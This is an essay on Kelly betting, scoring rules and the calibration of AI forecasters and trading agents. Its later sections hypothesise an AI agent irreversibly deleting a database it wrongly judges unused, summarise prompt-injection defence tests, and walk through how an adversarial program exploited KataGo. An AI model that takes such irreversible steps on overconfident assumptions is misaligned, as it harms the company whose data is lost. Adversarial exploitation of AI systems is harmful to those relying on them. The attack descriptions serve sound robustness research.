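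These factors multiply from one bet to the next, so their logarithms add. Over many bets, the average change in the logarithm of wealth settles at

*p* ln(*b*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*)).

The slope of this expression with respect to *b* is *p*/*b* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* = *p*. The bettor should therefore divide its wealth according to the true probabilities and ignore the prices. Its growth rate per bet is then

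*D*(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true and stated probabilities. It is zero when the price is right and positive when the price is too high or too low. It also equals the amount by which the forecaster's average logarithmic score exceeds the best (lowest) possible average, so that excess measures how fast a Kelly bettor's wealth can grow by betting against the forecaster.

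A gambler who maximised average wealth would instead put everything on the underpriced ticket every time. Average wealth would grow faster, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. The gambler would go broke the first time the event did not happen.

The table compares two forecasters that both state a probability 0.009 too low.

| True probability | Price | Excess Brier score | Growth rate per bet | Bets per doubling |
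|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | about 49 |
| 0.509 | 0.5 | 0.000081 | 0.000162 | about 4,300 |

The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, but the bettor's wealth grows about 87 times as fast from the first. A ticket that costs a tenth of a cent and is worth one cent returns ten times its price on average, while a ticket that costs 50 cents and is worth 50.9 cents returns an average profit of less than 2%.

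The doubling time of 49 bets describes only the long-run trend. The bettor risks about 0.9% of its wealth on each event and loses that stake 99 times in 100. The other time, its wealth grows tenfold. After 49 bets, there is a 61% chance that none of the events has happened and the bettor has lost 36% of its money. After 1,000 bets, there is about a 99% chance that at least four events have happened, which is enough to put the bettor ahead. If ten have happened, which is the average, it has turned $1 into about $1.3 million.

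### Bettors who are also wrong

No real bettor knows the true probability *p*. If the bettor believes *b* and bets accordingly, its growth rate is *D*(*p*‖*q*) − *D*(*p*‖*b*). *Information Theory* (2013), a set of lecture notes, describes this as a comparison between the bookie's estimates and the gambler's. The bettor therefore gains in the long run only if its forecasts have a better logarithmic score than *q*.

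Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001, the true probability is 0.01, and the bettor's estimate is 0.05. The bettor is right that the tickets are too cheap, but it buys so many that its wealth shrinks by about 1% per bet. At this price and true probability, the bettor loses money in the long run if its estimate is above about 0.037.

With more than two outcomes, a Kelly bettor can lose even when its forecast has the better Brier score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes.

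| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bettor's forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The bettor's forecast is closer to the truth than the market prices are, but the bettor loses 28% of its stake on average. It bets too little on the third outcome, which is by far the most likely, because its forecast gives that outcome an even lower probability than the prices do.

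Gu and colleagues construct a safer strategy for each proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, the bettor buys tickets on each outcome in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price, and sells where the gap is negative. They prove that its expected profit is the sum of three terms:

- the amount by which the bettor's forecast outscores the price;
- a measure of how far apart the forecast and the price are, which is never negative;
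- minus the cost of pushing up the price by buying.

Because of the second term, a bettor can profit without being more accurate than the forecaster. Suppose the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the bettor's forecast is 0.9. The bettor's forecast is less accurate than the price, but each ticket it buys still earns 10 cents on average. A profit against an overconfident forecaster therefore shows that the forecaster's prices were wrong, but not that the bettor's forecasts were better.

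The third term suggests that the forecaster can defend itself by raising its price as people buy. An automated market maker does this by formula, and Gu and colleagues show that the second and third terms then cancel, so the bettor profits only from being more accurate. With the logarithmic market maker that researchers have used to measure contradictions between AI forecasts, a bettor who moves the price of a ticket from 0.001 to the correct price of 0.01 earns 0.0141 on average. That equals the Kelly growth rate, but the bettor earns it only once because the price is then correct. A forecaster that returns to 0.001 for every new dam will pay it each time.

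### What a stake cap does

The forecaster can also limit how many tickets it sells. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected gain on each bet, because his winnings don't compound.

If the forecaster sells only one $1 ticket per event, its expected loss is the difference between the true probability and the price. That is 0.9 cents for each of the two forecasters in the earlier table, so the one that said 0.001 no longer loses more than the one that said 0.5. The next table shows the forecaster's expected loss at different prices when the true probability is 0.01.

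| Price | Growth rate per bet without a cap | Bets per doubling | Expected loss per ticket with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0019 | about 357 | 0.5 cents |
| 0.001 | 0.0141 | about 49 | 0.9 cents |
| 0.0001 | 0.0362 | about 19 | 0.99 cents |
| 0.000001 | 0.0822 | about 8 | 0.9999 cents |
| 0 | infinite | none | 1 cent |

Without a cap on tickets, each tenfold cut in the price adds about 0.023 to the bettor's growth rate. At a price of exactly 0, the bettor can take unlimited tickets and ruin the forecaster the first time the event happens. With a cap of one ticket per event, a forecaster that sets the price at 0 loses only 1 cent per ticket on average, because the true probability is 1%. Over 1,000 events it would lose about $10, compared with $9 at a price of 0.001. Most of the danger in setting a price very close to 0 therefore comes from letting the bettor choose how many tickets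 to buy.

The cap has to limit what the forecaster might pay out. Kelly's gambler has a limit on what he spends, which protects the forecaster much less. At a price of 0.001, one dollar buys 1,000 tickets with an expected value of $10, so the forecaster loses $9 on average. At a price of 0.5, the same dollar buys two tickets and the expected loss is under 2 cents. At a price of 0, a spending limit doesn't restrict how many tickets the gambler can take.

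The cap also has to apply to the total bet on related events. If the forecaster sells one ticket on each of 1,000 dams in the same earthquake zone, one earthquake could make it pay on hundreds of them. Its expected loss is the same as for unrelated dams, but it needs far more money in reserve.

### The bettor's wealth as evidence

Other people can also use a bettor's winnings to judge the forecaster. In Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), a sceptic tests a weather forecaster by starting with $1 and betting against the forecasts each day, never risking more than the current balance. Having $1,000 after a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that multiplying the starting money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

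The mathematician Jean Ville proved that if the forecaster's probabilities are right, a bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its money by 20, and similarly for any other factor. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) calls this Ville's principle. It holds because every bet is fair when the probabilities are right, so the average wealth of a bettor that starts with $1 stays at $1. If the bettor had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, it could stop betting when it got there, and its average would be above $1.

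Ville also proved that for any event with probability 0, some betting strategy makes the bettor's wealth grow without limit if the event occurs, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes. For example, a fair coin has probability 0 of landing heads forever, but if it does, a gambler who bets everything on heads at every toss will double their money each time.

The growth rate determines how long the test takes. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) proves that the average number of bets needed to multiply the bettor's money by 20 is at least ln 20 divided by the best growth rate. When the true probability is 0.01 and the price is 0.001, this is 2.996/0.0141, or about 213 bets. The actual average is somewhat higher, though at most about 377, because the bettor's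 money grows tenfold each time the event happens and usually overshoots the target. Two events in the first 179 forecasts would be enough. When the true probability is 0.509 and the price is 0.5, the same gain takes about 18,500 bets.

A large gain may still be luck, and bettors can mislead people by reporting only their successes. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tests 20 chemicals, betting $1 on each. She loses the first 19 bets and gets $20 from the last. If she reports only the last bet, she seems to have multiplied her money by 20, but she broke even across all 20 bets.

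The bettor in the 213-bet example knows the true probability from the start. A bettor that has to learn it can use a strategy devised by the information theorist Thomas Cover, which in effect spreads its money across every possible fixed stake and lets the successful ones grow. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that after *n* bets, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth is at most ½ ln(*n* + 1) + ln 2 below what the best fixed stake in hindsight would have given. After 1,000 bets, the bettor has at least 1/63 of what that stake would have produced, which would typically leave it with around $20,000 for each dollar it started with. If it did only as well as the bound guarantees, its average log-wealth would reach ln 20 after about 480 bets instead of 213.

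This weakens the excuse that the forecaster lost to someone who knew more. Cover's bettor knows nothing about dams and uses only the prices and past results, which the forecaster also has. The forecaster may not be at fault for the first few losses, but if it still charges a tenth of a cent after ten failures in 1,000 cases, it is failing to adjust its prices to its own results.

Forecasters can also test each other by betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that when everyone in a market bets by Kelly's rule, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities, and wealth moves towards whoever forecasts best. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes judging forecasting models by having them bet against each other in this way, and treating each model's share of the money as the probability that it is the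 correct model.

Suppose two models start with $50 each, the first assigns an event a probability of 0.001, the second assigns it 0.01, and the market price is 0.0055. If the event happens, the first model ends up with $9.09 and the second with $90.91. Bayes' theorem gives the same ten-to-one ratio, starting from even odds between the models. If the event does not happen, the first model gains only 23 cents. If the first model had assigned the event a probability of 0, it would have lost all its money when the event happened and could never have won any back.

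All of these tests depend on the event happening often enough. If dams failed once in 10,000 cases and the forecaster estimated once in 100,000, it would be wrong by the same factor of ten, but the bettor's growth rate would be only 0.00014. A 20-fold gain would take about 21,400 bets.

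## Whether AI forecasters are too certain, and what it costs them when they trade

The evidence on whether AI forecasters are too certain comes from forecasting tests with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and from AI agents that have traded for weeks or months. No AI forecaster has a public record of 21,400 bets on one-in-10,000 events.

### Level with the best human forecasters

On average, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Each season, the forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had won by 20 points a year earlier and by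 1.25 in spring 2026, when Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI systems. Most AI forecasters are still much worse. A team of all 274 AI systems that entered in summer finished 12 points behind the professionals, who also took the top four individual places.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it adjusts statistically for differences between the questions they answered and those the AI systems answered. It says this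 adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Some of this accuracy may come from market prices. On many ForecastBench questions, the AI system can see the current price on a prediction market, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that nobody has checked whether the leading systems make independent forecasts or just combine market prices. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair, because the accuracy of a system that copies the market doesn't show how it would forecast an event that has no market.

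Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a forecaster handles unlikely events, because saying 0% when it should have said 1% barely changes its Brier score. To tell whether AI forecasters are too certain, we have to look at their forecasts near 0% and 100%.

### What happened to events that Claude put below 10%

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five language models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model received only the question and the rules for settling it. It had to answer yes or no and rate its confidence that the answer was yes from 0 to 100. The correct answer was yes for 40% of the questions.

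| Number given for "yes" | Claude Opus 4.5: forecasts | Claude Opus 4.5: share that happened | GPT-5.2: forecasts | GPT-5.2: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 19% | 1 | 0% |
| 10% to 50% | 141 | 30% | 0 | – |
| 50% to 90% | 103 | 55% | 195 | 44% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 70% | 104 | 34% |

Claude's 36 forecasts below 10% averaged 5.4%, but seven of the events happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, seven or more would have happened only about 0.3% of the time. A bettor who bought a ticket on each event at Claude's price, with each ticket paying $1 if the event happened, would have paid $1.94 in total and collected $7. The sample is small, so the true rate for such events could be from about 8% to 36%. Claude also had no news from the previous six months. It should have given less extreme probabilities to allow for that, but the result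 may not apply to forecasters that can search the web.

GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, gave numbers that missed the actual frequencies by 39.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Claude. Nel concludes that reasoning made calibration worse, but probably misread GPT-5.2's numbers as probabilities of yes. Only one of the 300 numbers was below 50, so if they were probabilities of yes, GPT-5.2 would have answered yes to almost every question and been right about 40% of the time. Its answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered no and given a number above 50. This suggests that the number was its confidence in its own answer.

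The instructions encouraged this. They asked for confidence that the answer was yes, but then told the model that if it was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time. If we read the numbers as confidence that its answer was correct, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. Overconfidence of about 15 points is still a serious fault. Even when GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, its answer was wrong about 28% of the time.

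Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 seem to have had the same problem. Going by the numbers they gave, they should have been right on about half the questions, but they were right on about two thirds. Claude should have been right on 66% and was right on 69%, so it seems to have mostly followed the instructions. KalshiBench therefore can't rank the models by calibration, and its best evidence about unlikely events is Claude's seven out of 36.

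### Forecasts made with more information

Models did much better when they had recent news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models the same news reports and market prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 6.9 for the market prices. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

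This is the best evidence that AI forecasters are not generally too certain, but many of the extreme forecasts were probably easy. Three quarters of the events were in sports, and each event had more than 50 yes-or-no markets on average, such as one for every team that might win a championship. A forecaster can safely give most of those teams almost no chance, especially if it can see that their market prices are also low.

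Other failures look like a lack of confidence. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had human experts review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes several of these forecasts, all made in October 2025.

| Event | Agent's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million people vote in New York's mayoral election | 25% | More than 2 million voted |
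| The UN Security Council passes a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year | 8% | Passed on 17 November |
| The US or Venezuela confirms direct talks by the end of the year | 10% | Trump called Maduro on 21 November |
| The Argentine peso falls at least 8% by the end of the year | 85% | It fell about 5% |

In the New York case, the agent noted that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many. That comes to 1.34 million, but the agent called the ratio unstable and settled on 25%. FutureSearch considers the first three cases underconfident because the agent found the right argument but gave it too little weight.

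The same cases look like excessive certainty to a bettor, because caution about surprising conclusions can make a forecaster too sure that nothing surprising will happen. An agent that gives the UN resolution 8% because it doubts its own argument will sell a $1 ticket on the resolution for 8 cents. These cases don't show how often such excessive certainty occurs, because the experts reviewed only the agent's worst forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give 8% to some events that then happened, and those would be among its worst forecasts.

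A larger test also found cautious forecasts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or prices. On the half that settled from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster that gave every question a probability equal to the overall share of yes answers would have scored worse, at 0.216. The Claude models tended to make the same hedged predictions, and the newer ones were no better than the older ones.

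You can't tell from an average score whether the few forecasts near 0 were justified. But the models' similarity matters to anyone who bets against them or relies on them. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between different models' per-question errors was 0.42 on older questions and 0.62 on newer ones. If one model gives an event too low a probability, others probably do too, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

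### Why a few hundred questions cannot test a 1% claim

Claude's 36 forecasts were enough to cast doubt on a claim of about 5%, but testing a claim of 1% takes far more forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives many independent events a 1% chance each, and we want at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is too certain. The table shows how many of those events must happen before we can conclude that it is too certain, and how often we would detect a forecaster whose 1% events really happen 2% of the time.

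| Forecasts of 1% | Events needed to find fault | Chance of finding fault if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 900 | 15 | 4% | 79% |

Only some of the forecasts in a 300-question benchmark will be as low as 1%. If 30 are, the top row applies, and the test will miss the error 88% of the time. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% as reliably as in the bottom row would take about 9,000 forecasts. Tests need even more forecasts when the questions are related. One heat wave can settle a dozen temperature markets, which then provide little more evidence than a single market would.

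Small tests can still detect large errors. If events that a forecaster puts at 1% actually happen 10% of the time, a test of 30 forecasts will detect the error about 82% of the time. But a bettor can profit from a much smaller error. Someone who buys tickets for 1 cent when they are worth 2 cents will double their money on average, yet a benchmark of ordinary size would probably not detect the mispricing.

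### What one surprise can show

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that in November, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

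We can judge what this surprise shows by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that events these forecasters put at 5% happen 5% of the time, and the second is that they happen 30% of the time. Suppose we initially thought the first was ten times as likely as the second. The proof was six times as probable under the second, so the odds that the forecasters are calibrated fall from 10:1 to 10:6. We should trust them less, but they are still more likely to be calibrated than not.

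No alternative could shift the odds by more than a factor of 20, because none can give the event a probability above 1, which is 20 times 0.05. Likewise, $1 of tickets bought at 5 cents would have paid $20. If the forecasters had said 0.1%, the limit would have been 1,000, and if they had said 0, the proof would have shown they were wrong. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence against a cautious forecast but strong evidence against an extreme one.

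Forecasters who put 100 events at 5% should expect about five to happen. Those five will attract the most attention, so one missed forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster is too certain. The case against these forecasters is stronger because it doesn't rest on one example. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts deny that there is a problem. If he is right, a bettor could profit from the repeated error, but that wouldn't show that the same forecasters are too certain about elections or dams.

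### Six models with $10,000 each

Trading tests a forecaster's probabilities against prices that other people are willing to pay. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and choose their own trades, and all six lost money.

| Model | Trades | Share of settled positions that won | Return |
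|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 31% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 52% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 29% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15% | −30.8% |

Together, the models lost about $14,400 of their $60,000. They made 2,916 trades, but the sample is smaller than that suggests because they held only 700 positions until the event was settled. At least 71% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so a model that predicts the weather badly could lose heavily here and still forecast elections well.

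The share of winning positions doesn't show whether a model was too certain. Someone who wins half the time on $1 tickets loses an average of 20 cents per ticket if they pay 70 cents for each, but makes 20 cents if they pay 30. Trading costs also caused some of the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents might only be able to sell at 48 right afterward. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and most lost money on those trades on average. Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results don't show whether a model was too certain, simply wrong, or trading too often.

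The same models lost an average of only 1.1% in a month on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. They may have lost less because they chose better bets or because the prices were more favourable.

Software outside the models limited the losses. It rejected any trade that would put more than 15% of an account into one market or that the model could not pay for, and the models could not borrow. These limits prevented any single mistake from emptying an account, but they didn't protect against related bets in different markets losing together. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead in early February, but on 11 February it lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several related positions fell in value at once.

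### The same forecasts at different stakes

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of an agent's forecasts from the size of its bets. Their agent, Raven-Agent, had traded on Polymarket with real money and recorded its forecasts. They calculated what different betting rules would have earned on 58 of those forecasts, using the market price for events that had not yet been settled.

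| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stake in proportion to the perceived edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on each forecast that passed the filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Filters, hard limits and a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

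The perceived edge is the gap between the agent's probability and the market price. For example, the market price implied a 34.6% chance that crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of March, while the agent gave 82%. Its perceived edge was 47 percentage points, so under the second rule it would stake more than nine times as much on this bet as on one with an edge of 5 points. When the agent disagreed sharply with the market in these records, the agent was usually wrong, so the second rule put the most money on its worst forecasts.

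The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% every time. With the same forecasts and the same total stake, letting the agent's confidence set the size of each bet raised the loss from $62 with flat stakes to $322. The $62 loss could still be bad luck, since its interval includes zero, but the $322 loss is too large for that to be likely.

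The profit in the last row is less convincing. It depends on 42 trades and on rules the agent's own developers wrote. The intervals also treat the trades as independent, although some of the markets were related. When Wang and colleagues added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, and the interval included zero. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 from 20 predictions.

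Still, the comparison suggests that hard limits can help. Raven-Agent's software rejects a trade if the data is old, confidence is low or the market has too little trading. It caps the stake on each trade, on each event and in total, and stops opening new positions after large losses. The language model cannot override these rules, so they also apply when it is confidently wrong. This matters because the agent often bets that dramatic events won't happen. At one point, all seven of its open positions were bets against an event.

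### Six months of trading by thousands of agents

The longest record comes from a company that ran two groups of trading agents between February and August 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first group had 3,505 accounts, which traded volatile cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and only 16% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, which would have ruined most strategies.

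The second group, of 500 to 599 agents, traded perpetuals, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Most of these accounts held $10,000 of simulated money but traded at live prices. Together they lost $217,000 in about seven weeks. In a later comparison with human traders on the same exchange, the agents made money on 41% of their trades and the humans on 50%.

These agents used leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. At five times leverage, a 20% fall in the asset would wipe out the trader's stake, so the exchange liquidates (closes) the position slightly before that happens. Liquidations made up 205 of 6,400 closed positions, or 3.2%, but accounted for 74% of the total amount lost on losing positions.

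The agents did not adjust their leverage for how likely such a fall was. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, but the median leverage was 5x in every group. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

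Users' settings and the agents' trading strategies mostly caused these liquidations, though the result looks like that of a forecaster that treats a large fall as impossible. Users set their agent's appetite for risk with a slider, and the agents' leverage mainly followed that setting. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and whose users had also chosen the highest trading frequency, though these agents held only 11% of the positions.

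The developers told the agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation, but the agents bet just as much as before. They did the calculation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. The positions they opened in those turns ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think the agents stated the figure when they already intended to trade aggressively.

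A rule that automatically closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better. Applied to the agents' past trades, it would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. No rule for closing positions, including this one, would have made the agents profitable. Automatic exits also protect an agent only when they are in place, and during one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without them.

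The simulation probably understates the danger because it charged no funding fees, executed every trade at the current price, and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

### How much of the loss comes from overcertainty

When an agent stakes a fixed amount, its certainty affects only whether it bets. If it pays 60 cents for a ticket worth 50, it loses 10 cents on average whether it thinks the true value is 61 cents or 99. Extra certainty increases its losses when it makes the agent bet more. In the Raven-Agent comparison, which measures this effect directly, $260 of the $322 lost at scaled stakes, or about 80%, came from letting the perceived edge set the stakes. But that figure comes from 58 forecasts by one weak forecaster, and it covers all misplaced confidence in disagreements with the market, not just certainty about unlikely events.

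The other records don't allow a similar estimate. In Prediction Arena, the models chose their own stakes, but nobody compared their probabilities with the results. In the second group of crypto agents, fees account for $69,000 of the $217,000 lost. Much of the rest came from liquidations at leverage that users had largely chosen, so most of those losses cannot be attributed to the models' beliefs.

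A forecaster can also lose money without being too certain. Yang and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by betting $1 on every market, on whichever side its forecast favoured. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market but would still have got back only 94 cents per dollar. A forecaster that repeated the market's prices would have got back 90 cents, so a forecaster can lose that much without disagreeing with the market. A trading loss is therefore poor evidence of overcertainty unless someone has recorded the agent's probability, the price and the stake for each trade.

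### AI traders that report profits

Two companies that sell AI forecasts say their systems make a lot of money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of one, Preseen, said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

If the first account is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. By Ville's principle, a bettor facing correct prices has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever doing that. Even if we hear only about the winners, tens of thousands of people would have had to try before one such success became likely. The more natural explanation is that many prices on Kalshi were wrong and the AI found them.

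This fits the other agents' losses. The companies' systems are built for forecasting and can examine hundreds of markets a week, while the models in Prediction Arena had general instructions and a basic search tool. An AI trader with better forecasts can profit from one with worse forecasts, just as a human can.

Such profits are hard to repeat on a larger scale. The founder did not expect to multiply the $2 million by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. Other people with similar systems had also started to compete for what was left.

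## Deployed agents that dismiss an unlikely possibility which turns out to be real

Even an agent that never trades makes a bet whenever it acts on an assumption that might be false. It gains something if the assumption is true and does some damage if it is false. Nobody has to offer the bet, and the loss can fall on people who never agreed to it.

### The point at which an agent should refrain

Suppose an AI agent is tidying up a company's computers and finds a database that nobody seems to use. Deleting it saves $1 in storage, but if somebody does use it, the company loses $10,000. If the chance that somebody uses it is *e*, the average result of deleting it is

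(1 − *e*) × $1 − *e* × $10,000.

This is positive only if *e* is below 1/10,001, so the agent should not delete the database if the chance of error is above about 1 in 10,000. Deleting it has the same payoffs as selling a $1 ticket that pays $10,001 if somebody uses the database.

Now suppose the agent puts the chance that someone uses a database at 1 in 100,000, but people actually use 1 in 1,000 such databases. The agent expects to gain 90 cents per deletion but loses an average of $9. The table shows how these amounts change with the cost of a mistake.

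| Cost of a wrong deletion | Highest acceptable chance of error | Agent that says 1 in 100,000 | Agent that says 0 | True average result of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 101 | Deletes | Deletes | +$0.90 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | Deletes | Deletes | −$9.00 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | Refrains | Deletes | −$999 |

An agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 100,000 makes the wrong decision only when a mistake would cost between about $1,000 and $100,000. If it would cost less, deleting is the right choice anyway, and if it would cost more, the agent refrains because even 1 in 100,000 is too great a risk. An agent that puts the chance at 0 deletes no matter how much a mistake would cost.

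The agent could ask around first. An inquiry that always found any users would save $10 per database on average, but the agent thinks it would save 10 cents, so it won't pay more than that. An agent that puts the probability of users at 0 won't pay anything, just as the dam forecaster wouldn't pay for an inspection.

### When someone else picks the case

Suppose the agent now puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 1,000, which is correct, and a mistake costs $100. It deletes databases and comes out about 90 cents ahead on each, on average. But suppose all its mistakes involve one unusual kind of database, which it always misjudges. Someone who wants to harm the company can show it only databases of that kind, and it will lose $100 every time.

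The agent is still calibrated, but only on average over ordinary databases. That gives little protection against an adversary who chooses the cases. An adversary with a copy of the agent wouldn't need to know the weakness in advance. They would find a mistake after about 1,000 random tries, and could then use the same trick repeatedly.

Similarly, *Position* (2025), a security paper on defences for machine-learning models, observes that an attacker needs to find only one undefended route. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, adds that the attacker moves last and can adapt to the defence in place. The defences that held up best in its tests restricted where an agent could get the inputs for its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

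### The Go program that was sure it was winning

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to its neural network's evaluation of any position.

The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then retrained the attacker, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

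The new attack won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than enough to make KataGo superhuman. Even when KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often fell sharply just one move before the attacker captured the ring. At KataGo's implied price of 1 cent, a buyer of tickets that paid $1 if the attacker won would have collected about 97 cents per ticket on average.

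KataGo had learned to estimate its chances of winning by predicting the results of games against itself, and its estimates were much more accurate in those games. But when playing itself, it never built and attacked rings this way, or did so too rarely to learn from it. The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. Unlike the bettor in the dam example, who knew more about dams than the forecaster did, the attacker had only learned where KataGo went wrong.

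People could learn the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon won almost none of its games, but further training brought its win rate back up to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives the results of attackers trained or retrained against each program.

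| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, with more of that training | 65% | 4,096 |
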